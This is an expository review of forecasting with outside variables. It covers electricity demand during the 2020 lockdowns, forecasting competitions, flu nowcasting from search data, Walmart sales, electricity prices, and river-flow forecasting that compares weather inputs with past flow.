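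The choice of covariate also affected forecast accuracy. A model based on output growth alone predicted a large rise in unemployment that did not happen. Using the real interest rate minus growth instead gave far better forecasts, because it reflected the very low interest rates that followed the Bank of England's cuts.

### When knowing the driver prevents the failure

Suppose a series equals 100 + p·x, where p is 1, and the driver x rises permanently from 0 to 10. A model with x as an input can forecast the series without error if four conditions hold: the forecaster measures x, has estimated p correctly, and knows the new value of x in time, and the relationship stays the same. The table shows what happens when one condition fails and nobody corrects the model.

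| What goes wrong | First forecast | First error | Later errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| The model lacks x and uses the old average | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| The forecaster estimated p as 0.4 | 104 | 6 | 6 |
| The new value of x arrives one step late | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| The constant falls from 100 to 85 at the same time | 110 | −15 | −15 |

In the last row the series falls to 95, so a persistence forecast would miss by only 5 at first and then be exact. A forecast that uses correct information about the driver does worse, because it predicts a rise that the change in the relationship more than cancels. Lucas argued that a new policy can change a relationship in this way.

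Adding the latest error to each forecast would remove the later errors when the model lacks x, has the wrong p or has an outdated constant. But it would do harm when x merely arrives late, because the model has already recovered by the second step and the correction would raise that forecast to 120.

A forecaster who has to predict x doesn't need to be very accurate to gain something. Hendry and Mizon's 2011 paper shows that including a driver forecast reduces the average error if the forecast is closer to the driver's new average than the old average is. Here any forecast between 0 and 20 would do. (For a driver that has not shifted, Ashley's stricter condition applies.)

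Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, distinguish information about "normal forces" from information about "break drivers", such as new laws, wars and natural disasters. Many break drivers, like the British seat belt law, have no precedent in the data, so forecasters can't estimate their effect from it.

### French electricity demand in the 2020 lockdown

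The lockdowns of 2020 tested forecasting models that already used good data on outside causes. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied a generalized additive model, the type their employer, the electricity company EDF, uses as its main forecasting tool. This type of model adds up separate effects and can learn each one as a curve. Their model's inputs were temperature, the type of day, the time of year, and demand one day and one week earlier.

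Obst and colleagues trained the model on data from 2012 to August 2019. They gave it measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in predicting the weather did not affect the results. For comparison, they fitted an ARIMA model, which used only past demand.

They then used a Kalman filter to update the additive model, keeping the shape of each curve fixed and treating its size as a drifting state. One version also raised the variance of the states at the start of the lockdown to speed up learning. The table gives average absolute errors as a percentage of demand.

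| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| Additive model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Additive model with ARIMA errors | 1.34 | 4.28 | 2.65 |
| Additive model with Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| The same, with variance raised at lockdown | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |

The additive model's error more than tripled in the first month of the lockdown. The ARIMA model's error rose by a third, because relying on lags alone made it less sensitive to the change, but its error had been so much larger beforehand that it remained the less accurate of the two.

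The additive model failed because its inputs did not include the decisive cause, the closure of businesses and the order to stay at home. It did use the previous day's demand, but it had learned the normal changes from one day to the next, such as the rise from Sunday to Monday, and during the lockdown every day resembled a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues retrained all the coefficients on lockdown data, only those on past demand changed much. The coefficient for Mondays fell sharply and the one for Saturdays rose.

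The filter with the raised variance reduced the error by 43 percent in the first month and 48 percent in the second. It did this without any new covariate, by adapting quickly to recent demand. Someone had to supply the date the lockdown began, which was easy here but would not be easy for a gradual or unnoticed change.

No filter could learn from French lockdown data on the first day. Italy had locked down a week earlier, so Obst and colleagues measured how the coefficients of an Italian model had changed and applied those changes to the French model. Over the first two days, the adjusted model's typical error was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the unadjusted model and 2,674 MW for the filter with the raised variance. But Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the adjusted model's average error was 6.09 percent, almost twice that of the unadjusted model.

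Other researchers looked for data to represent the missing outside cause. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) reports that case numbers and data on people's movements improved forecasts. Its method also uses weekends from before the stay-at-home orders as extra training data, because they resemble lockdown days. An LSTM, a simpler gated network and an ordinary network performed about equally well, which suggests the inputs mattered more than the type of network.

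### A forecasting competition after the first lockdowns

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) reports a test on the hourly demand of an unnamed city. Teams had to forecast each day from 18 January to 16 February 2021, using weather forecasts and demand up to 8 a.m. on the previous day. The persistence benchmark repeated the most recent complete day of the same type. Of the 20 teams that finished, only nine clearly beat it. The top five had skill scores between 20 and 30 percent, and the next four scored 10 percent or less.

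All the leading teams used recent demand to retrain or update their models. The winners, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), show in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* how much this helped. They trained four models on data up to the end of 2019 and tested them on data from before and after the lockdowns. All but the autoregression also used weather and calendar data. The table gives mean absolute errors in megawatts for a city where demand averaged about 1,100 MW.

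| Model | January–February 2020, fixed coefficients | January–February 2021, fixed coefficients | January–February 2021, Kalman updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| Additive model | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The models are best compared within each column, since the autoregression's error almost halved in the 2021 test period, which seems to have been easier to forecast. Before the pandemic, the autoregression's error was 36 percent higher than linear regression's. A year later, with the same coefficients, it was 36 percent lower than linear regression's. Updating hardly improved the autoregression but halved linear regression's error, making it the lowest of all. Weather and calendar data were still useful after the lockdowns, but only once the model had relearned how demand responded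 to them.

The speed of updating greatly affected the error. When de Vilmarest and Goude assumed that the true coefficients never change, the filter's gain shrank over time. Under this assumption, linear regression had an error of 15.7 MW, and the neural network had an error of 22.9 MW, higher than with no updating. A large state variance chosen on 2020 data gave the best results. A method that estimated the variances as it ran did almost as well, with an error of 11.5 MW for linear regression.

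De Vilmarest and Goude also used past errors to improve the forecasts of an outside cause, the weather. The temperature forecasts that came with the data were wrong by 3.0 °C on average in 2020, while repeating the temperature from the same hour one or two days earlier gave an error of only 2.1 °C. Correcting the forecasts with a regression on their recent errors reduced the average error to 1.7 °C.

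Their winning entry combined many models and had an error of 10.84 MW. During the competition they kept adjusting the combination to the latest results. They later calculated that keeping their first version would have given an error of 10.51 MW.

The competition tested how well methods could forecast after a shift rather than whether they could predict one. By January 2021 the teams had about ten months of data from after the first shutdowns, and Farrokhabadi and colleagues caution that the same methods might not perform as well if conditions suddenly changed again.

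## 2011 to 2022: Contests and field tests that supplied outside variables

Electricity companies already knew that temperature drives demand, so their main problem in 2020 was keeping the estimated effect up to date. In other fields, it was less clear that outside variables would improve forecasts. Between 2011 and 2022, researchers compared forecasts of tourist numbers, flu, supermarket sales and electricity prices with and without outside variables. These variables made the tourism forecasts worse. In the other three fields, the best forecasts used them, always together with the series' own past.

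### Tourist numbers

*The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared lag-based methods, including exponential smoothing and ARIMA, with causal models that also used economic variables, such as prices in the destination relative to prices in the tourists' home country. It tested them on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series. The lag-based methods were more accurate, and on yearly data even persistence, which repeats the last observed value, was hard to beat.

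The causal models had a handicap because they needed forecasts of the economic variables. To measure its effect, the researchers also ran the models with the values that the variables later took. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, point out that, surprisingly, the models did better with forecasts of the economic variables than with the true values. They conclude that the relationship between tourism and these variables had changed during the study. In support of this, models whose coefficients could drift over time did better than models with fixed ones, though they were still less accurate than models that used only past values of the tourism series.

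A short calculation shows how wrong a coefficient has to be for this to happen. Suppose a model multiplies a driver x by 1, but the driver's true effect is now b. Let x have variance 1 and the noise variance 0.25, and suppose the forecast of x captures 64 percent of its variance, as extrapolating one step does in the hidden-driver example. The mean squared errors are then:

| True effect b | Model with true x | Model with forecast x | Driver left out |
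|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Apart from noise, the error is (1 − b)² with the true x and b² without the driver. With a forecast of x that captures a share s of its variance, the error is s·(1 − b)² + (1 − s)·b², which lies between the two. When b is below one half, the error is therefore smallest without the driver and largest with the true x, whatever the quality of the driver forecast. A poor forecast of x varies less than x itself, so it reduces the error caused by a coefficient that is too large.

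The last row has the same ranking as the tourism competition. The algebra is more complicated with several economic variables, but the ranking suggests that the models overstated the variables' effects by a factor of two or more. Either the effects had shrunk, or the models had estimated them badly. The 1,311 tourism series are available for re-use, but *Tourism competition data* (2016) notes that the economic variables are not, so outsiders can't easily find out which explanation is right.

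*Bagging in Tourism Demand Modeling and Forecasting* (Athanasopoulos, Song and Sun, 2017) cites several earlier studies in which causal models forecast more accurately, so the competition did not settle which approach is better for tourism in general. The paper's own models use only past values of economic variables, so they don't require forecasts of those variables. The paper also uses bagging, which repeats the choice of variables on many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts, so that a small change in the data affects the forecast less.

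They applied this to quarterly arrivals in Australia from six countries. Prices, exchange rates and output reliably predicted arrivals until the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in the third quarter of 2008, but not afterwards. Bagging improved the forecasts in almost every setting except the period after the failure. Averaging can reduce errors from choosing variables on limited data, but every resampled version of the data still reflects the old relationship.

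### Google searches and flu

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports each week the percentage of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but the figures arrive one to three weeks late. In 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends to estimate the current percentage from the number of people searching for certain terms.

Searches are a covariate but not a driver, since they don't cause flu. People search when they are ill, but also when they see news reports about illness. Searches are useful because Google has this week's searches before the CDC has this week's figure.

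During the 2012–2013 flu season, Google's estimates were more than double the official figures. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* summarizes its authors' findings from a March 2014 report in *Science*. Google's engineers had chosen not to use earlier CDC reports in the model, and its errors were autocorrelated and seasonal, so they were partly predictable.

The *Science* report also compared the mean absolute errors of three approaches: 0.486 percentage points for Google's estimates, 0.311 for a model that used only past official figures and the time of year, and 0.232 for a model that used both sources. Searches contained information that the official figures lacked, but Google's model lost more information by ignoring those figures than it gained from searches. According to the report, changes to the search engine were probably part of the problem. For example, Google had begun to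 suggest related searches, which can increase searches for flu treatments without any increase in flu.

*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* reports a similar result for a model that continually re-estimates its coefficients. Adding Google's estimates to past flu levels reduced the mean absolute error on new data by 16.0 to 52.7 percent, depending on how much history the model used.

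Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015) went back to the individual search terms in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*. ARGO is an autoregression with 100 search terms as covariates. Each week it re-estimates its coefficients on the previous two years of data, with a penalty on their total size that sets most of them to exactly zero. The table gives root mean squared errors divided by that of persistence, so a value above 1 is worse than repeating last week's official figure. The last column gives the correlation between estimated and actual week-to-week changes over the whole period.

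| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2009 swine flu outbreak | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season | Correlation of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Google Flu Trends plus three lags | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Three lags | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Google Flu Trends alone | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

In the 2012–2013 season, the typical error of Google Flu Trends was about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for persistence. (Its good result for 2009 may partly reflect hindsight, because Google revised the model after that outbreak.) Yet over the whole period it tracked weekly changes almost as well as ARGO, and much better than the lags alone. Its estimates were often at the wrong level but moved in the right direction, and the latest official figure is a good guide to the level.

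Adding Google's estimate to three lags captured little of this benefit. That model has a single coefficient for all the searches, so when people begin to search differently, it can only reduce the weight on all of them. ARGO can drop the individual terms that have become unreliable. It kept 14 terms in an average week, compared with 38 for an earlier method that also chose among individual terms but had no lags. Yang and colleagues explain that many terms add nothing once the model includes past flu levels.

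ARGO still made mistakes when flu or search behaviour changed abruptly. At the start of the 2009 outbreak, which came outside the normal season, its estimate was too low because the lags pulled it towards the usual spring level. The next week, the model gave less weight to the lags and more to the searches. At the height of the 2012–2013 season, a surge in searches caused errors in every method that used them. ARGO placed the peak one week off, while Google Flu Trends was about four weeks off. Google closed Flu Trends in 2015. Yang, Ning and Kou (2021) extended the approach to single states in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics*, adding the correlation between flu levels in different states to the model.

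### Walmart sales

Spyros Makridakis's M4 competition, won by a hybrid of smoothing and an LSTM, supplied no outside variables. Several commentators asked for them, and the next competition, M5, included them. M5 used daily sales of 3,049 products in ten Walmart stores in California, Texas and Wisconsin, from January 2011 to June 2016 (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). The data contained 30,490 series, many with no sales on most days. Teams had to forecast the last 28 days.

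The covariates were each product's weekly price in each store, a calendar of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which people could spend food benefits from the government's SNAP programme. All were known-future covariates, because a retailer sets its own prices and the dates are public.

The benefit days show what such a variable can add. In many states, a tenth of the recipients get their money on each of ten days a month. Those days fall on different weekdays each month, so a weekly seasonal pattern can't represent them. Suppose sales are normally 100 and rise to 110 on ten benefit days in a row. Simple smoothing with a = 0.1 then forecasts 106.5 for each of the next 28 days. That is 6.5 too high on the 20 ordinary days that follow and 3.5 too low on the next benefit days. A model given the benefit calendar can learn the pattern from five years of repetitions.

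The organizers compared each forecast's squared error with the squared error of persistence on past data, and gave more weight to series with higher revenue. They also scored forecasts of totals, such as sales per department or state. Their most accurate benchmark was exponential smoothing without covariates. They fitted it separately to each of the 30,490 series and added up the forecasts to get the totals.

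| Result | Teams | Share of 5,507 teams |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate than persistence | 2,666 | 48.4% |
| More accurate than seasonal persistence | 1,972 | 35.8% |
| More accurate than the best smoothing benchmark | 415 | 7.5% |
| More accurate by over 10 percent | 106 | 1.9% |
| More accurate by over 20 percent | 5 | 0.1% |

The 7.5 percent probably understates how well the teams did against smoothing. After a first phase, in which teams could test their methods on an earlier 28 days and see their scores, 2,939 of them submitted nothing more. If all 415 successful teams were among the 2,568 that submitted in the final phase, their share was 16 percent. Many teams also picked the wrong entry. If each team's best submission had counted, 672 would have beaten the smoothing benchmark. Makridakis and colleagues blame the poor choices on misleading scores from the first phase, which covered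 only four weeks.

The winner, YeonJun In, used decision trees, which split the data by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the price is below a certain level or average sales last week were above three. Many small trees are built in turn, each correcting the errors left by the ones before. The inputs included past sales, prices, events and benefit days, so the effect of a price cut could depend on how well the product had been selling. YeonJun In trained separate models for each store, each product category within a store and each department within a store. Each model had two versions, one that used its own earlier forecasts as inputs and one that did not, and the final forecast for a product averaged the forecasts of six models.

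The winning margin of more than 20 percent may not all be due to the covariates, because the winning method also learned from many products at once and averaged several models. Either change could have improved on smoothing without any information about prices. A 2016 study of retail sales by Ma, Fildes and Huang, cited by Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos, gives a clearer indication of what covariates add. Data on a product's own promotions improved forecasts substantially, but data on competing products' promotions added little.

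### Electricity prices a day ahead

In many countries an auction sets the price of electricity for every hour of the following day. The price is roughly the running cost of the most expensive power station needed to meet demand in that hour. Wind and solar plants cost almost nothing to run, so the price depends mostly on how much demand they leave for other plants.

Suppose demand is 50 gigawatts both today and tomorrow, and wind supplies 10 today but forecasters expect 20 tomorrow. Other plants then have to supply 30 gigawatts tomorrow, down from 40 today. If each gigawatt changes the price by €2 per megawatt-hour, tomorrow's price will be €20 lower. Past prices contain hardly any sign of this drop, but grid operators publish forecasts of both demand and wind.

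These forecasts are even more useful than their accuracy suggests. If the wind turns out to supply only 15 gigawatts, the day-ahead price does not change, because the bidders acted on what they expected. For this purpose the forecast itself is close to being the driver, and Ashley's condition on the accuracy of driver forecasts is easy to meet. (Bidders may have better forecasts than the published ones, so some error remains. A fair test also has to leave out any forecast that came out after the auction closed.)

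In 2021 Jesus Lago and colleagues released a benchmark with six years of hourly electricity prices from each of five markets, and day-ahead forecasts of quantities such as demand and wind output. Kin Olivares and colleagues used such data to test NBEATSx, a version of the neural network N-BEATS that accepts outside variables. Its errors were nearly 20 percent lower than those of the original, which uses only past prices, but at most about 5 percent lower than those of specialized price models. Since the specialized models already used the day-ahead forecasts, these inputs seem to have mattered more than the type of network.

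*LightGTS-Cov* (Shang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reported a similar result. It started from LightGTS, a small network that forecasts from lags and was already trained on many other series, and added a module about a tenth of that network's size to process covariates. The module adds a correction to the lag-based forecast, which can stay close to zero when the covariates are uninformative. The extended model was consistently more accurate than the original on electricity prices and power generation. It also beat other models that use covariates, whether or not it received known-future values. The Chinese company Inspur, where several of the researchers work, has used it to forecast day-ahead prices from the weather and the published plan of how much each source will generate the next day.

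### Why the results differed

The four fields differ in whether forecasters knew the covariates' values for the forecast period, how much information the covariates added beyond the lags, and how much data there was to estimate the covariates' effects.

| Field | Covariate values for the forecast period | Contribution beyond lags | Data for estimating the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism | Had to be forecast | Negative | Separate series, many of them yearly |
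| Flu | Known for the week in question | Large when the model could reweight search terms | Two years of weekly figures |
| Walmart sales | Known in advance | Probably substantial, but not measured separately | Over five years of daily figures for 30,490 series |
| Electricity prices | Published forecasts | Errors nearly 20 percent lower with NBEATSx | Six years of hourly prices per market |

With less data, an effect must be stronger to be worth including. Suppose k covariates with perfectly known coefficients would remove a share R of the error variance that is left after using lags. Estimating the coefficients from n observations increases the remaining variance by a fraction of about k/n. The error variance is then (1 − R)(1 + k/n) times its original size, so the covariates help only if R is larger than k/(n + k).

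| Observations | R needed with one covariate | R needed with ten covariates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 4.8% | 33% |
| 104 weeks | 1.0% | 9% |
| 2,190 days (six years) | 0.05% | 0.5% |

With ten covariates and 20 observations, the approximation is rough and the real requirement is higher. In the hidden-driver example, measuring the driver up to today removes 15 percent of the error variance left by a forecast from lags alone, and also knowing tomorrow's value raises the reduction to 65 percent. If that driver were one of ten candidates and the other nine were useless, 20 yearly observations would be too few for its past values to improve the forecast, although knowing its future value could still help. With 104 weekly observations, both would help.

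The same formula shows why ARGO needed its penalty. With all 100 search terms and 104 weeks of data, the terms would have to remove about half of the remaining variance before they improved the forecast. With 14 terms, they would have to remove about 12 percent, although choosing the 14 from the same data also adds error. The problem is much smaller with Walmart's data, because a model can estimate the effect of a price cut from thousands of products together, as long as that effect stays the same.

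## 2018 to 2026: River flow forecast from rain and from its own past

The contests over tourism, flu and supermarket sales seldom showed how much of a forecast's accuracy came from outside variables and how much from the series' own past. River flow allows a cleaner comparison. Rain and melting snow drive the flow, the river has almost no effect on the weather, and many countries have decades of daily records of both weather and flow. In 2018, Frederik Kratzert and other hydrologists began using LSTMs to predict flow from weather. Researchers have since run the same kind of network with and without past flow as an input.

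### Why river flow is autocorrelated

A catchment is the area of land that drains to one point on a river. Much of the rain that falls on it first enters soil, groundwater, lakes or snow, and reaches the river days or months later. The simplest model of this is a single store that releases a fixed fraction k of its water each day. Let R(t) be the day's rain, S(t) the water in the store after that rain and Q(t) the flow, all in millimetres of water spread over the catchment. Ignoring evaporation,

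S(t) = S(t−1) − Q(t−1) + R(t), with Q(t) = k·S(t)

Yesterday's store held Q(t−1)/k, and putting that into the first equation gives

Q(t) = (1 − k)·Q(t−1) + k·R(t)

This has the same form as the British grid operator's effective temperature, with rain in place of air temperature. Flow therefore has an autocorrelation of 1 − k at lag 1 even if each day's rain is unrelated to the previous day's.

In this model, a forecaster can calculate exactly how much water is in store from either yesterday's flow or perfect records of past rain, and so needs only one of them. Past flow becomes valuable when the rain records are wrong. The table shows how far, in millimetres, the forecasts for a slow catchment and a fast one fall short when the gauges miss a 20 mm storm. Each forecast uses the recorded rain for the day it predicts.

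| Day, counting the storm as the first | Slow (k = 0.1), rain only | Slow, rain and yesterday's flow | Fast (k = 0.9), rain only | Fast, rain and yesterday's flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

Using yesterday's flow in the forecast removes 81 percent of the total squared error in the slow catchment but only 1 percent in the fast one, where nearly all the damage happens on the first day.

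Real catchments store water in several places, and river flow doesn't reflect all of them. In a cold winter, flow can stay low while deep snow builds up. A forecaster who sees only the low flow has no sign of the spring flood, but one who also has records of winter precipitation and temperature can estimate how much snow is left to melt.

### Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency

Hydrologists usually score forecasts with a measure that J. E. Nash and J. V. Sutcliffe proposed in 1970:

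efficiency = 1 − Σ (actual flow − forecast)² / Σ (actual flow − mean flow)²

It is a skill score that compares the forecast's squared error with the squared error of always predicting the river's mean flow over the test period. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the mean scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

The mean is a very easy baseline to beat on a slow river. With a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.95, persistence scores 0.90 one day ahead. The same score would be remarkable on a river that rises and falls within a day.

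### Adding yesterday's flow in 671 American catchments

Feng, Fang and Shen (2019), in *Enhancing streamflow forecast and extracting insights using long-short term memory networks*, trained one LSTM on 671 catchments across the United States, chosen for their low level of human disturbance. The model's inputs were six daily weather variables, including precipitation and temperature, and 17 fixed features of each catchment, such as slope and soil depth. They trained it on data from October 1985 to September 1995 and tested it on the following ten years. Every model in the table received the recorded weather for the day it was predicting, so errors in weather forecasts did not affect the results.

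| Model | Median efficiency |
|---|---|
| Standard hydrological model, fitted to each catchment | 0.64 |
| Linear AR(1) with weather, fitted to each catchment | 0.66 |
| LSTM with weather only | 0.73 |
| Ordinary neural network with weather and yesterday's flow | 0.77 |
| LSTM with weather and flow 30 days earlier | 0.76 |
| LSTM with weather and flow 3 days earlier | 0.80 |
| LSTM with weather and yesterday's flow | 0.86 |

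Adding one number a day, the previous day's flow, to the LSTM's inputs improved its forecasts in 96 percent of the catchments and cut the median share of variance left unexplained from 27 to 14 percent.

The linear regression also had yesterday's flow, yet it did worse than the LSTM that had only weather. It used only the current day's weather and gave each millimetre of rain the same effect, although rain on dry soil produces much less flow than rain on wet soil. Because it tended to underestimate peaks, Feng and colleagues suspect that it also lacked the long memory needed to track snow and groundwater. Giving it 365 days of past flow did not help. Its low score is therefore partly due to its simple form. The score also doesn't measure how well past flow alone would forecast, since none of these models used past flow without weather.

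The benefit shrinks as the flow reading gets older. In the single-store model, a reading from N days ago removes a share (1 − k)^(2N) of the squared error that a missed storm causes. With k = 0.1, that is 81 percent after one day, 53 percent after three and almost nothing after thirty. In the American data, the median unexplained share fell by about 48, 26 and 11 percent at the same three ages. The gain at thirty days suggests that some catchments have much slower stores, such as deep groundwater. With k = 0.02, the model gives 30 percent at thirty days. Feng and colleagues found no clear benefit from readings about two months old or older.

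Adding older flow readings to yesterday's did not improve the forecast, much as Yule had found with sunspots. Three days of past flow gave the same median efficiency as one, and entering a hundred days as separate inputs lowered it to 0.84 because the network overfitted.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether past flow helps because it reflects rain from long ago that the network no longer takes into account. They added averages of past rain instead of past flow, and the forecasts barely improved. They concluded that past flow is useful because it shows how much water the catchment is holding. The test doesn't rule out that past flow also corrects for errors in the rain records, since averages of those records contain the same errors.

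### Where past flow helped and where it did not

The gains were largest where flow was strongly autocorrelated. In one Michigan catchment, where thick glacial deposits feed the river with groundwater, the weather-only network consistently predicted too much flow in dry periods. Its efficiency reached 0.96 when it was also given the previous day's flow, which made up for the lack of any input describing the deposits.

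Wetlands, like groundwater, can make river flow autocorrelated. In the Prairie Potholes of the northern plains, thousands of small wetlands hold water back until a heavy storm connects them to each other and to the streams. The rivers there have almost no flow in dry periods, but floods drain slowly. In one such catchment, adding yesterday's flow as an input raised the forecast's efficiency from 0.43 to 0.92, mostly by improving predictions of peak flow.

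Both versions of the network did very badly near the Mexican border. Rivers in these dry catchments rise and fall within a single day, so yesterday's flow is almost no help in predicting today's peak. Daily rain totals are also a poor guide, because such floods can depend on how hard the rain falls from minute to minute. Finer rain data would probably improve forecasts there more than any number of lagged flows.

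### Peaks that arrive a day late

*Data assimilation and autoregression for using near-real-time streamflow observations* (Nearing, Klotz and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on 531 of these catchments with three sets of weather data instead of one. The better data raised the weather-only network's median efficiency to 0.796. Adding the previous day's flow raised it further to 0.879. This gain was smaller than in the earlier study, as would be expected if past flow partly makes up for faulty rain records.

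They also measured how well each version predicted peaks. An observed peak counts as missed if the forecast has no peak within a day before or after it. The figures below are medians over catchments.

| Measure | Weather only | With yesterday's flow | With yesterday's flow, half withheld in training | Data assimilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 0.796 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 0.862 |
| Peaks missed | 35% | 25% | 26% | 25% |
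| Timing error of peaks (days) | 0.263 | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.444 |

When yesterday's flow was added to its input, the network missed fewer peaks, but its timing error grew by almost half. The paper's text says that timing improved, but its table shows the opposite. Nearing and colleagues explain that when the weather data give no sign of a flood, the first sign in the network's input is the next day's flow reading, so the network predicts the extra peaks late.

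A rough calculation supports this. The share of peaks caught rose from 65 to 75 percent. If the extra peaks were all forecast one day late and the others kept their average error of 0.263 days, the new average would be about 0.36 days, close to the 0.385 in the table.

The fall in missed peaks therefore overstates the benefit for flood warnings. A persistence forecast places every peak one day late, so it would miss none under this definition. Late information can still improve forecasts of how long high water will last, but people living beside the river need the warning a day earlier.

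### Missing readings

River gauges break, and in many places someone has to read them by hand, so recent flow readings can be missing. When they are, a network trained on complete records can forecast worse than one that never had past flow. During training it could always use yesterday's flow, so it probably had little need to learn to track the stored water from the weather.

Nearing and colleagues limited the problem by withholding half of the past flow readings during training, in gaps that averaged five days. The network filled each gap with its own earlier forecast, and an extra input marked each value as measured or forecast. Training this way lowered the median efficiency by only 0.007 when no readings were missing, but it kept the network at least as accurate as the weather-only version until about 90 percent of the readings were missing.

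Even in catchments left out of training, the version given yesterday's flow generally did better than the weather-only version did in catchments it had trained on. A new gauge can therefore improve forecasts before it has built up a long record. But in a group of catchments in the Midwest and the Southeast, past flow made forecasts worse, and Nearing and colleagues don't know why.

### Data assimilation

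Hydrologists used recent flow long before they had LSTMs, mostly through data assimilation. They adjust the model's state (the amounts of water in its stores) rather than its inputs, so that simulated flow agrees better with recent measurements. The Kalman filter is one way to do this. In the example of the missed storm, measured flow on the first day is 2 mm above simulated flow. The store releases a tenth of its water each day, so it must hold 20 mm more than the model calculated. Adding those 20 mm corrects all the later forecasts.

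With several stores the answer is less obvious, because extra water in the soil and extra water underground can both explain a high flow. Jamaat, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?*, used a model with five stores: snow, meltwater held in the snow, soil moisture, and an upper and a lower underground store. For each forecast, their program searches for the amounts in the stores at the start of the last five days that best reproduce the flow measured since. If the fit improves, it keeps those amounts and runs the model forward to the next day.

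They also tried correcting the recorded rain from a few days earlier. Correcting both the stores and the rain raised the median efficiency of one-day-ahead forecasts from 0.75 to 0.82. Correcting the stores helped much more than correcting the rain, which helped moderately with high flows.

Nearing and colleagues applied the same idea to their weather-only LSTM, adjusting the contents of its cells instead of amounts of water. As the table shows, this was slightly less accurate than supplying yesterday's flow as an input. It also took about two hours to compute forecasts for the ten test years, compared with half an hour. Its advantage is that when no flow readings arrive, the forecast is the same as the weather-only network's. Both methods forecast peaks late, which suggests that the delay comes from the flow readings and not from how a model uses them.

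### A year's forecast with the weather supplied

The American tests used past flow only alongside weather. In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts from past flow alone with forecasts that also used weather, in 1,582 German catchments. Chronos-2 is a pretrained forecasting model from Amazon, so it can forecast a river without further training. The researchers gave it records from 1970 to 1999 and had it forecast daily flow for 2000.

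| Method | Median efficiency |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, past flow only | 0.15 |
| Chronos-2, past flow and weather | 0.68 |
| Several LSTMs combined, trained on these catchments, weather only | 0.90 |

After further training on the German data, Chronos-2 matched the combined LSTMs, even though it had no information on soil or elevation.

The difference between 0.15 and 0.68 is an upper bound on what real weather forecasts would add, because the model received the precipitation, radiation and temperature actually recorded in 2000, which nobody could have known in advance.

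Past flow could also add little to the forecast over such a long horizon. If flow behaves like an AR(1) series with a daily autocorrelation of 0.95, the last reading explains 90 percent of the variance one day ahead, but only about 2.5 percent on average over the 366 days of 2000. Much of the 0.15 probably comes from the seasonal pattern. The result is very weak evidence of how well past flow would predict the next day's flow.

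The models in this experiment also needed past flow to learn how rivers respond to rain. Chronos-2 had to infer each river's response from the earlier records, which it could not have done without flow measurements. Even the LSTMs that took no past flow as input had been trained on decades of it.

### Forecasts with real weather predictions

A test by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts suggests how much accuracy depends on knowing the weather. Taccari, Tazi and colleagues (2026), in *AIFL*, trained an LSTM on reconstructed weather from 18,588 catchments around the world, then trained it further on the centre's forecasts so that it could learn to correct their typical errors. Its inputs did not include past flow. In 2,003 catchments between 2021 and 2024, its median efficiency was 0.53 with weather forecasts made one day ahead. With forecasts made six or more days ahead,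 the median was below zero, which is worse than always predicting the mean flow. The network still predicted roughly the right total flow but got the timing wrong.

This probably exaggerates the decline. The researchers appear to have used equally old forecasts for all 180 days of the network's weather input. A real forecaster looking six days ahead would have good data for nearly all of those days and would need long-range forecasts only for the last few. The network had also trained only on one-day forecasts, so it could not have learned to rely less on the poorer ones.

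Past flow might recover some of the loss, depending on how slowly the catchment drains. In the single-store model, if rain is unrelated from one day to the next, water already in the catchment accounts for a share (1 − k)^(2h) of the variance in flow h days ahead. Rain that has yet to fall accounts for the rest.

| Fraction of the store released each day | 1 day ahead | 5 days ahead | 10 days ahead | 30 days ahead |
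|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 82% | 67% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 35% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

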